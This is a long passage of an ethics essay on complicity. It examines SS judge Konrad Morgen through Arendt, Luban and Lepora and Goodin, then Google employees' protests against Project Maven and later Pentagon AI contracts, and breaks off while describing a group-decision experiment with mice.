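Morgen could not charge Hitler or Himmler, so he looked for lesser crimes. His biography, Pauer-Studer and Velleman's *Konrad Morgen* (2015), describes this as an attempt to obstruct the system. He arrested Maximilian Grabner, the head of the Auschwitz Gestapo, for killing 2,000 prisoners without orders. He persuaded an SS court in Berlin to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann, whom he accused of misappropriating diamonds. In December 1943 he wrote to Himmler to ask for a special court for "political crimes" in the camps. The phrase was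 code for the killing of Jews.

In the autumn of 1944 an SS court in Weimar tried the former Buchenwald commandant Karl Otto Koch, the camp doctor Waldemar Hoven, and Grabner. The synopsis of *Konrad Morgen* credits Morgen with the convictions of several commandants, two of whom were executed, but he was unable to prosecute anyone for the extermination itself. Pauer-Studer concludes that he never came close to endangering the killing machinery, and says that Himmler allowed the Weimar trial to deter commandants from corruption.

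### The case for staying

Suppose an official discovers that his organisation is committing a terrible crime. He cannot stop it, even by resigning. If he stays, he can save some victims whom nobody outside the organisation could save. If he leaves, those people will die, and the only benefit will be to his conscience. He therefore ought to stay.

Arendt rejects this argument, but she reports it fairly. After the war many Germans told her generation that they had stayed in their jobs to prevent worse, and that the people who withdrew had thought only of their "precious souls". On this view, refusing to choose between two evils is irresponsible, since one of them will happen anyway.

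The insider's argument is stronger than the one the older chemist put to George, who could only hope to slow research on weapons that might never be used. The insider says that particular people are alive because of him. He also admits that the organisation is evil and that he works for it, so Arendt's reply to people who say they were only cogs does not answer his argument.

Morgen had a good argument for staying in the SS. Few people except an SS judge could arrest an SS man. If he had resigned, his successor might well have investigated only embezzlement, as Himmler wanted. Nobody asked Morgen to kill anyone or to draw up a transport list. A prisoner at Auschwitz who knew what Grabner was doing would surely have wanted Morgen to stay until he had arrested Grabner.

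### Arendt's reply

Arendt writes that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". An official might agree to a law that bars Jews from some professions in order to avoid one that bars them from all. A year later the government proposes something worse, and the complete ban now looks moderate. At each step he compares the proposal with a worse alternative instead of with what he would have thought decent at the start.

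Arendt thinks that totalitarian governments exploit this deliberately. The extermination of the Jews followed a very gradual series of measures, and people accepted each one on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She also points out that the people using the argument after the war were generally the civil servants whose expertise had kept Hitler's government running, not the conspirators who had tried to overthrow him.

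These claims are about what happens to people, so they can be tested against evidence. The law professor David Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tests them on two lawyers who stayed. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, was the Interior Ministry's specialist on Jews. He helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 and fought to narrow their definition of a Jew. Helmuth James von Moltke, who hated the Nazis, advised military intelligence on international law and argued against shooting hostages and prisoners. Luban finds that neither man's principles weakened in office. He concludes that Arendt got it "quite wrong", because it is at least possible to stay without moral collapse.

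Two men can show that it is possible but not that it is likely, and Luban doesn't claim that they were typical. Lösener is also weak evidence. Much of what we know about his motives comes from his own memoir, and he accepted second-class status for Jews as long as they could live with it, so his moral standards were lower than Moltke's to begin with.

Morgen partly bears out Arendt's warning about forgetting. He had predicted that a judge in his position would become jaded, yet the gas chambers still shocked him. But according to The JC's *The only SS judge who brought Nazis to trial*, he continued after the war to defend his ideal of the SS, and condemned only the individuals who had betrayed it. He remembered that the extermination was evil, but never seems to have accepted that the organisation he was trying to clean up was evil too. Prince's *A Good and Virtuous Nature May Recoil*, a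 reply to Luban, argues that a person may serve a regime that does evil if the good she hopes to do is urgent enough and she keeps her moral clarity. Morgen's aim was certainly urgent, but he lacked that clarity about the SS.

Arendt's point about concessions is more damaging to Morgen. She notes that the Third Reich still forbade theft, bribery and needless cruelty, and thinks this is partly why consciences dulled so easily. In a 1942 memo, Himmler permitted the shooting of Jews from "political" motives but forbade it from "sadistic" ones. Morgen enforced a similar distinction when he charged Grabner with killing prisoners without orders. A guard at Birkenau who heard about Grabner's arrest could have concluded that the SS punished murderers, and that he was not one because he had orders.

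### How to tell whether an insider did any good

The lesser-evil argument depends on the factual claim that fewer people suffered because the insider stayed, and the insider is a poor witness to this. Lösener wrote his memoir in 1950, when he had strong reason to stress the lives he had saved. Morgen's testimony also contains errors. Holocaust Controversies' *On the SS judge Konrad Morgen's Monowitz confusion* (2023) quotes him telling the Nuremberg tribunal that the extermination camp at Auschwitz was Monowitz, an industrial site, when it was Birkenau. He was probably confused rather than lying, but if he could misplace the gas chambers, we should not rely on his memory alone for what he achieved.

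Records from the time are better evidence. Moltke wrote to his wife in April 1943 that he had saved "10 days of their lives" for hundreds of thousands of people, meaning that he had delayed the conscription of civilians in occupied countries for forced labour. The claim is modest and specific, and he made it in private, before anyone had asked him to justify himself.

Luban lists several reasons Lösener may have done less good than it appears. An exemption on paper did not guarantee that the person survived. Lösener thought he had persuaded Himmler to spare 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages, but Himmler may have had his own reasons. The ministry might not have replaced Lösener with a fanatic. He also held the post for ten years, and his memoir does not say what he did when he wasn't fighting over definitions. Any harm he did in that time counts against the good, as does any reassurance his colleagues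 drew from seeing him at work.

The 2,000 people in the case against Grabner were already dead, so the figure measures the harm Grabner had done, not the harm Morgen prevented. To show that Morgen reduced the killing, we would need to know whether fewer prisoners died at Auschwitz after Grabner's arrest than before it, and whether the number fell further than in camps Morgen never visited. We would have to count deaths from gassing separately. Even a fall in unauthorised killings might mean little, because a camp official who was afraid of a judge could ask for an order to kill next time.

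Pauer-Studer discusses the consequentialist objection that Morgen's work helped the SS function more efficiently. Removing embezzlers might have made the SS better at murder. *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, a reply to Luban, argues more broadly that his approach is too individualist and neglects the structure in which the lawyers worked. One judge's record might look good even if the existence of SS courts did harm overall.

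Morgen did at least arrest Grabner, which stopped him from killing more prisoners. This may well have saved lives, but the evidence about the trials does not show how many. Morgen's biographers compare his efforts to "straightening the pictures in a madhouse".

### A judge without justice

Pauer-Studer focuses more on how Morgen described himself than on how much good he did. Kutz's idea of participatory intention does not fit Morgen well, because he did not mean to take part in the worst crimes of the SS and thought his mission was to rid it of crime. She therefore looks for his complicity in his professional role.

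She starts from games. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be a basketball player, but if he rejects the rules that make the game what it is, he is no longer playing basketball. Professions have rules of this kind, and also a standard that defines success. For a court this standard is justice, even though particular judges sometimes aim at something else. In simpler words, her three principles are:

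1. If your profession commits you to the rules of a practice, you cannot reject those rules outright and still claim the profession.
2. If the practice has a standard of success, you cannot reject that standard either.
3. If you work in an institution that makes the standard impossible to meet, your claim to belong to the profession is incoherent.

Morgen claimed to be a judge in the ordinary sense. He spoke of his university training and the German civil service tradition, and he charged Koch and Hoven under the old paragraphs on murder and manslaughter. But the SS courts belonged to a state in which Hitler's orders were law and whole groups of people had no legal protection. Morgen knew this. He told American interrogators that Hitler had been the highest lawgiver and supreme judge, and he told the Nuremberg tribunal that no court-martial could try its own supreme commander. Pauer-Studer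 concludes that Morgen could not coherently claim to be serving justice, and that he had every reason to see this.

She considers a simpler principle, that anyone whose professional role depends on an organisation is complicit in what it does, but rejects it as too strong because someone inside might be trying to subvert the organisation. Her account allows for this, which is an advantage over accounts that condemn every employee.

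However, incoherence is a different fault from complicity. An SS judge who said that his court existed to serve Himmler and that he had no interest in justice would be describing his work accurately and coherently, but he would plainly be more complicit than Morgen. Pauer-Studer accepts that the law on disputes between landlords and tenants worked more normally under the same dictatorship, at least for Germans who were not Jewish. A judge in that area who exaggerated how just his court was would be deceiving himself, but he may have done very little to help with murder.

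Pauer-Studer could answer that she offers only an indirect test. It shows that Morgen cannot use the excuse that he was just a judge, and the second SS judge isn't trying to use it. This is a fair reply, but showing that an excuse fails does not show what the person did wrong. For that she relies on another idea, that a person who acts within a practice confirms its standards. The charge against Grabner seems to be an example, since it counted killings as murder only when they had not been ordered. But Grabner was a murderer, so the charge was also deserved, even though it came from an unjust court. How bad it was for Morgen to bring the charge depends on how much it supported the SS and what else it achieved, and we cannot learn either from the coherence of his self-description.

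### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that contributing to another person's wrong is still wrong in itself, but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

Lepora and Goodin discuss the aftermath of the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Over two million people fled the country, and the armed forces that had carried out the genocide took control of the refugee camps and used the civilians as a human shield. The United Nations refugee agency let militia leaders compile the lists for distributing food, which made it easy for them to steal it. Aid organisations had to choose between strengthening the killers by staying and abandoning desperate people by leaving. Lepora and Goodin think medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic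 was justified, even though it made the organisations complicit. They think aid organisations should refuse to help when the harm would overwhelm the benefit.

On their account a person is complicit if she voluntarily makes a contribution that she knows, or should know, could help with a wrong. She does not have to share the wrongdoer's aims. Four factors determine how much blame she deserves, before anyone considers the good that she did:

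- **Badness (BF)** is how bad the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility (RF)** depends on whether she acted voluntarily (V), knew that she was contributing (Kc) and knew that the act she contributed to was wrong (Kw). For both kinds of knowledge, it counts against her if she could and should have known.
- **Contribution (CF)** depends on how central, close to the wrong and reversible her help was, when she gave it, and how far she planned the wrong or followed the wrongdoer's plan.
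- **Shared purpose (SP)** is how far she shared the wrongdoer's aims, and how strongly.

The notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* give the formula for blameworthiness (CB) as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

To apply it to Morgen and the gassing of Jews at Auschwitz, we can score every factor from 0 to 1, which makes the highest possible result 2. The numbers below are illustrative, and other people would choose different ones. The badness of the extermination is 1. Morgen stayed voluntarily but under some pressure, so V is 0.8. He should have suspected that his courts helped the SS to keep order, but it wasn't obvious, so Kc is 0.5. Once he had learned what was happening at Birkenau, Kw was 1. The formula does not fix how to combine these three, but responsibility has to be zero if any one of them is zero, so multiplying them is a natural choice. This gives an RF of 0.4. He had no role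 in the gassing, so CF is only 0.05. He opposed the extermination but wanted the SS to be strong and respected, so SP is 0.1. The result is:

CB = (0.4 × 1 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06

The table compares this with his position before he knew about the gas chambers, assuming he could not have known, and with that of an imaginary colleague who did the same job, knew everything and approved.

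| Person | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgen before he learned of the gassing | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Morgen afterwards | 0.4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| A colleague who approved | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The first row covers only the gassing. Morgen knew about other SS crimes much earlier, and each of them would need its own calculation.

The formula puts the three in a plausible order, but its second half leaves out badness, so sharing a trivial aim can count for as much as sharing a terrible one. Someone who cheerfully gives a little help with a petty theft (RF = 1, BF = 0.01, CF = 0.05, SP = 1) scores slightly over 1. Someone who knowingly but reluctantly provides half of what a mass murder requires (RF = 1, BF = 1, CF = 0.5, SP = 0) scores only 0.5. We can avoid this by giving a low SP score to anyone whose shared aim is not very bad, but then SP is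 partly a score for badness. A review of the book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, describes the framework as "a bit clunky" but useful for thinking through one's options. This seems right, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement.

The 0.06 figure also leaves out whatever good Morgen did. On Lepora and Goodin's view, he was justified in staying if the lives he saved outweighed his contribution to the wrong, though he would still have been responsible for that contribution. Because it was so small, saving even a few lives might have been enough. But if his prosecutions saved nobody, nothing justified even a small contribution to mass murder.

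### When to leave

Luban thinks that an official may stay only as long as he keeps trying to prevent some concrete evil and has enough freedom to act to succeed. Moltke's position met both conditions. When twenty-four colleagues opposed him on the persecution of Jews, he appealed to his superiors and persuaded them. Luban agrees with Arendt that an official should leave once that freedom is gone. He also warns against what James Thomson, who resigned from the US government over the Vietnam War, called the "effectiveness trap", in which an official keeps quiet to preserve his influence and never ends up using it.

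Morgen repeatedly exceeded his authority, and he had already lost his rank once for annoying Himmler. But he had little room to act, because everything he did needed Himmler's permission, and Himmler had ordered the worst of the crimes.

Morgen's decision to apply to the SS is hard to excuse, since he did it to rescue his career and not to save anybody. His decision to stay in the autumn of 1943 is easier to defend. He had just learned about the extermination, he had a chance to arrest Grabner, and he could not yet be sure how far Himmler would let him go. A conscientious person might have stayed a few months to find out. By the time of the Weimar trial, a year later, he should have left, because he knew by then that he could prosecute thieves and men who killed without permission, but not the people who ran the gas chambers.

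Morgen could have asked to return to the front. This was dangerous, but he had already served there, and Kitterman's research suggests that the SS would probably not have killed him for asking. Or he could have fled to Switzerland after all and told people there what he had learned at Auschwitz. Moltke used official journeys to pass information to the Allies, though they did not trust it. Testimony from an SS judge who had inspected the camp himself would have been harder to ignore. Neither option would necessarily have saved anyone in 1944, but either would have ended Morgen's own contribution and could have achieved more than another corruption trial.

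After the war, Morgen could still have told the truth about the SS as a whole, but on 8 August 1946 he testified for its defence at Nuremberg. Harvard Law School's transcripts show that the defence lawyer tried to counter the charge that the whole SS was responsible for the exterminations by establishing that the camps had been a closed system. The Americans held Morgen until 1948, and he complained to one of his interrogators that he did not know why he was in prison, since he had investigated war crimes "like you are doing now". Unlike Morgen, the interrogator worked for a government that was willing to try the men who had given the orders.

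## Google employees and Project Maven: replaceable workers who refused together

Konrad Morgen tried to change the SS almost alone. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees asked the company to stop helping the US military analyse drone footage, and it agreed. Google could have replaced any one of them, so their protest is a good test of the claim that refusing is pointless. Unlike the typist's work at Stutthof, though, this work seemed right to many thoughtful people, and still does.

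### The letter

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to see whether AI could pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google was one of several companies that supplied algorithms. It took the contract through another firm, ECS Federal, an arrangement The Intercept (2018) describes as an attempt to conceal Google's part. Most staff outside the cloud division heard about the contract only in February 2018, five months after Google signed it.

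By April thousands of Google employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). They asked him to cancel Project Maven and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

Google answered that the work was "non-offensive". A spokesman added that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. The answer had some merit, since software that marks a lorry on a screen does not fire at it, but officers could use the marks to choose targets. The signatories had anticipated this argument. They wrote that Google "cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", as quoted in Software Ethics Casebook, a set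 of teaching cases. McKinsey's consultants relied on a similar division of labour when they said that they did execution and not policy.

More than 4,000 people signed, about 5 per cent of the full-time staff. About a dozen resigned. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported the first departures in May. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of the cloud division, told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, according to Associated Press' *Reports* (2018). She had earlier told staff that the deal was worth only $9 million, a figure she later admitted was wrong. The company had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

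### Irreplaceable together

Some months before the contract lapsed, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military work. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that the feature was not technically very hard to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. Yet the company's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, postponed it, according to one person who knew of the dispute. Another person said only that the nine had got its scope reduced.

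Arithmetic gives the simplest explanation of how replaceable people gain power by joining together. Suppose 100 engineers are able to build a feature and the job takes nine of them. If one refuses, 99 remain and the company can still build it. The same is true after 50 refusals. The company can no longer build it once 92 have refused, because only eight engineers are left. If exactly 92 refuse, each of them is pivotal, since any one of them could change her mind and become the ninth builder. If 95 refuse, no single refusal is pivotal, although together the 95 have stopped the feature.

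The real engineers were nowhere near such a threshold. They seem to have succeeded because replacing them would have caused trouble for Google. They were influential, other staff admired them for refusing, and a manager who reassigned the work would have faced an already angry workforce. So workers can be irreplaceable together in a weaker sense, in which the employer could find substitutes but decides that using them would cause too much trouble. This also fits the letter better, since the 95 per cent of staff who did not sign could surely have finished the Maven contract.

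The weaker sense makes each person's part easier to justify. On the strict arithmetic, a signature achieves nothing unless the total reaches the threshold. If executives respond to how damaging they expect a quarrel to be, each extra signature may raise their estimate a little, and has some small chance of changing their decision. Nobody can say which signature made the difference at Google, if any single one did. Each of the 4,000 could have predicted that her own refusal would achieve nothing, but the group's refusal did achieve something.

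### What the refusal changed

The protest changed the company for several years. In June 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons work, though not all sales to the armed forces. It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) attributes that decision to the principles, though Google also lacked security certificates that Amazon and Microsoft already had. According to a New York Times article that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant in March 2026 to rely on Google because it had walked away in 2018.

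Project Maven continued without Google. Kraus (2026) explains in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. The Maven team kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Meanwhile Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the platform that displayed Maven's detections to officers. One person on the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life" when its Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down.

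This partly resembles what the older chemist predicted to George, that a keener man would get the job, although Palantir was already working on its platform in 2018 and was not writing the same software as Google. Still, Palantir took up the work wholeheartedly. CSIS reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. By March 2026 every American combatant command was using the system, and the Pentagon planned to give it permanent funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the system helped American and Israeli forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of that year's war, and 13,000 within a month.

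The protest's effect on people on the ground is much harder to judge. An American drone killed ten Afghan civilians by mistake during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, and one member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for their deaths. Maven had no part in the strike, and he thought better software would have prevented it. He may be right that an algorithm could have noticed people the operators missed. But he had an interest in the project's reputation, and he was assuming that Google's departure delayed the software and that officers would have heeded its warning. In Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, and special operations troops at first disconnected it.

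Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that harm to civilians in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced there, and found no evidence that its early use reduced such harm. This does not show that the software caused the rise, because the number of strikes that relied on Maven is secret and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. Shabibi also describes a night in 2019 when Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had overlooked, near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack. The driver and his friend died, and a third man, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim.

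Google's staff could not have prevented that strike by refusing to renew the contract, and the algorithm that found the vehicle may even have been one that Google developed before it withdrew. So the protest stopped Google, possibly slowed Maven, and had no demonstrable effect on the number of people killed by drones. Judged by that number alone, the protest was a failure, or at best unproven.

### The protests that followed

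Google's later protests were less successful. TIME reported that in 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. That April, Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, which sells cloud computing to the Israeli government. Fortune (2024) quotes Google's claim that Nimbus was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads". The protesters said no executive had spoken to them in three years. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its published principles.

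Microsoft partly gave way in September 2025, when its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had switched off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Employees had protested for months, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them, including people who occupied Smith's office. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, so it is unclear how much the employees achieved. Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts, and the newspaper reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

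In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and xAI agreed. When Google was about to agree to the same terms for classified work, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter of protest. According to The Next Web, they argued that Google could not monitor what the military did on networks cut off from the internet, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* quotes their conclusion that Google should reject all classified work.

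Google signed the agreement in late April. It says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect this, according to legal experts cited in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). By early May, about 1,000 people had signed in protest, well under 1 per cent of a workforce that had more than doubled since 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, attributed the difference from 2018 partly to layoffs, which had weakened employees, and to companies' hopes that AI might replace engineers. She added that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that the 2018 protesters had used. Google's rivals had also already signed agreements.

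Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, concluded that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left, so he looked for one person it could not replace. He chose Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought a larger group would be easy to break up, because Pichai could offer a few of its members $15 million to stay, and the others would then stop believing that the threat was real.

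A rough calculation supports his claim. Suppose a threat to resign works only if ten people stand firm, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stand firm is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, against 90 per cent for a single indispensable person. With two extra members, the chance that at least ten stand firm rises to 89 per cent. But if the bonuses lower each person's chance to 60 per cent, the group of twelve has only an 8 per cent chance of success. In practice the chance would be lower, because each person who gives in makes the rest more nervous.

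Turner's alternative had the opposite weakness because it depended on one man. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the Pentagon's doubts about Google, but Google still made its deal. He left the company later in the summer, and Turner says no public information connects his departure with the contract.

Turner resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). In May, British staff at DeepMind asked for recognition of two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, in the hope of ending the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military (AFP, 2026, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*). This would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind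 workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori also left. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid, and she told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she could not stay at a company that would help to kill people. In 2018 an engineer who did not work on Maven could say that she was not helping the military. That is harder to say for someone who improves a general-purpose model that the Pentagon also uses, even if she intends her work only for the electrical grid.

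### Whether they were right to refuse

The cog argument is an excuse that people who believe in their work don't need. Supporters of military AI have serious arguments that helping to defend a democracy is good.

Armies exist to deter and resist attack, and an army with worse technology than its enemies may fail. General Chris Donahue, who used Maven to help Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022, told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you". His corps often passed the Ukrainians 70 possible targets a day, and once passed 267. Ukraine's engineers could hardly have refused such work on the grounds that nobody should be in the business of war. The 2018 letter would have ruled out tools for repelling an invasion as well as tools for drone strikes in Somalia.

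Better information may also spare people. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, gave some contractors a book about the rescue of Yazidi women from the Islamic State, because he believed AI could have made an American rescue possible. A colleague who had seen Americans fire on their own side in 2011 thought an algorithm would have recognised the mistake. Palantir now stresses the protection of civilians when it sells its software, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say it will save lives without saying how. The rescue and the friendly-fire case are two possible ways, but efficient targeting also lets commanders strike more often. An officer described approving the algorithm's suggestions in a quick rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Strikes can therefore kill more civilians in total even if each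 one is more accurate.

The argument from democratic control, by contrast, does not depend on the work's results. Voters elect a government, the government commands the army, and judges and legislators check both. Software engineers who decide what the army may have are making a public decision that nobody elected them to make. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument in 2019, when employees objected to selling headsets to the army. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that people had elected to protect their freedom. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, similarly defends working with governments so that democratic values prevail.

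This is a good argument against sabotage or secretly weakening a product that the army relies on, but a weaker one against refusal. Democratic control of the army means that soldiers obey elected civilians, and it does not oblige every citizen to build what the civilians order. A printer in a democracy may decline to print the government's posters. The Maven contract had also escaped much of the scrutiny that is supposed to make military decisions democratic, since Google had concealed its role and its own staff learned of it by accident, so the protest gave voters more information with which to judge the contract.

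But the argument gets stronger as refusal becomes more effective. One engineer's refusal leaves the government's policy intact, but if every company able to build a system refused, a few thousand people would in effect have vetoed it. They could reply that the government can still persuade them, pay more or pass a law. Turner's proposed contract is easier to defend than a blanket refusal, because it ruled out particular uses, such as targeting without human control, and allowed others, such as missile defence. Google also seems to turn down some work of its own accord. It stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently after an ethics review.

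Someone who thinks the Pentagon's uses of AI are mostly justified can therefore work on them without being complicit in a wrong, but someone who thinks they are mostly unjustified can't excuse herself by saying that a majority voted for the government. Arendt would ask both why they gave their support.

### Responsibility without blame

Most of the people who signed in 2018 had never worked on Maven, so it would be odd to call them its accomplices. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a reason why they might still have had a responsibility to act. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she wrote mainly about injustices that many people produce by acting normally, such as the conditions in factories that make cheap clothes. She thought that looking for a culprit often fails in such cases, and that everyone who contributes to the process shares a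 responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns the future, does not imply guilt, and can usually be carried out only with others.

People do not all have to do the same amount. Young named four considerations:

- **Power:** how much influence a person has over the process.
- **Privilege:** how much she benefits from it, and how easily she could change her ways without hardship.
- **Interest:** how much she stands to gain from a change, which gives victims a part to play too.
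- **Collective ability:** how easily she can act through a group that already exists, such as a union.

Dean had far more power than Liguori, and both had more than an office cleaner. Well-paid engineers with good prospects are privileged in Young's sense. Barakat had the strongest interest in better rules for drone strikes, but could not vote in America or use Google's mailing lists. Skerker's objection that an account of complicity can condemn every employee has less force here, since Young asks different things of different people and accuses none of them of the harm.

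On Young's account, responsibility depends partly on collective ability, so Google seems to have reduced its employees' responsibility when it closed its mailing lists and made organising harder. This is awkward, because an employer should not be able to relieve its staff of a duty by making them afraid. Young could answer that the employees still have power and privilege, and that people who cannot act through a group have a reason to build one, as the staff in London were trying to do. The executives who closed the lists would also bear more responsibility.

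Martha Nussbaum raised another objection in her foreword to the book. If a person has a responsibility to act and does nothing for long enough, she has failed to meet it, and it is hard to see why nobody should blame her. This seems right. Young's view explains why an engineer on another product should do something, but an engineer who knew, could easily have signed the protest letter and never did may also deserve blame. Responsibility for Google's contract is also easier to trace than responsibility in the clothing trade, because particular people negotiated and signed it. The usual questions about principals and accomplices still apply to them.

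### Changing a company from inside

The philosopher Lisa Herzog thinks that moral philosophers have paid too much attention to lone individuals, and political philosophers to whole societies, and that both have neglected the organisations in between. For her book *Reclaiming the System* she interviewed people about their working lives. In *How to face the moral challenges of organizations from the inside*, published by Oxford University Press, she argues that employees should keep their principles and their own judgement at work, discuss difficult cases with colleagues, and use what they know to change the organisation. She also thinks organisations should let people share knowledge and criticise.

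This gives employees an option between obeying and resigning, which many discussions of complicity overlook. Unlike Morgen's decision to stay to limit the harm, it is meant to change what the organisation does and how it decides. For a while Google was close to what Herzog recommends. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who left over Maven, recalled that in earlier years staff who thought a decision was bad felt their leaders really listened.

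Later events show how easily managers can take this away. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared for their careers and that her contract barred her from ever criticising Google, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the interviews. A spokesman replied that Google has safe channels for raising concerns and bans retaliation. Herzog doubts that goodwill will be enough. She asks what legal protection employees have and who owns the information they would need, and she favours cooperatives and other companies where workers hold some of the power.

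### When colleagues will not join

A duty to organise a collective refusal makes more sense as a duty to find out whether others are willing, and to join them if enough of them are, than as a duty to succeed. Success depends on other people, so a duty to succeed would bind almost no one.

The second half of this duty can produce a deadlock. Suppose 300 engineers would each refuse if 200 others did. There are enough of them, but if each waits for the others, none will refuse. Somebody has to show that she is willing, preferably in a way that risks little. Turner posted a message about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel, and more than 125 people marked it with a heart. He wrote to them privately, and within a day or two about 250 people had signed his petition to Dean. A signature, like a heart, lets the next person see that she won't be alone.

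So if the harm is serious, it is hard to justify skipping the first steps, because asking a colleague or signing a letter usually requires little sacrifice. Steps that require more need a better chance of success. The employees who lost their jobs over Nimbus acted bravely, but it would be harsh to blame a colleague with a sick child for staying at her desk. Dean could have risked much more, since any company would have hired him.

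Colleagues can have reasons other than cowardice for not joining a protest. Some of the 95 per cent who did not sign the 2018 letter thought the work was right, and people who think so have no duty to protest against it. Others may have been afraid or may not have heard about the letter. In 2026 many staff did not know about the Pentagon contract, because Google never announced it internally. An organiser whose colleagues don't respond should therefore find out why before she concludes that she is mistaken or that they are selfish.

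If she has tried and they still won't join, she is back in George's position, and what she should do depends on her job. An engineer asked to write targeting software she believes will kill innocent people should refuse, even alone. One who works on electrical grids, and whose improvements might someday reach a military model, has a weaker reason to leave and more reason to stay and try again.

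## Experiments on people who are one of many

An engineer may find it easier to carry on with her work if her colleagues will not join a protest. Psychologists since the 1960s, and more recently economists, have studied such effects by putting volunteers in situations where each is only one of the people who could cause a harm. Some experiments measure what people do when others share the work, and some measure whom people hold responsible.

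### Eight people and eight mice

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) describes an experiment with 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Everyone first watched a video of mice being gassed. About half of the subjects then decided alone whether to take €10, in which case the experimenters would gas a healthy young mouse, or to take nothing, in which case they would keep it in a comfortable cage with a life expectancy of about two years. The other subjects were in groups of eight, each with eight mice. Each member privately made the same choice between €10 and nothing, but all eight mice would die if even one member took the money.

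Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent took it, and all the mice died.

The deaths are less striking than they look, because the rule made them almost certain. If group members had behaved exactly like the people who decided alone, each refusing with a probability of 0.54, a group would have saved its mice with a probability of 0.54⁸, which is less than 1 per cent. Being in a group did raise the share of people who took the money, by a fairly modest 13 percentage points or so. A gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in 25 if groups made no difference.

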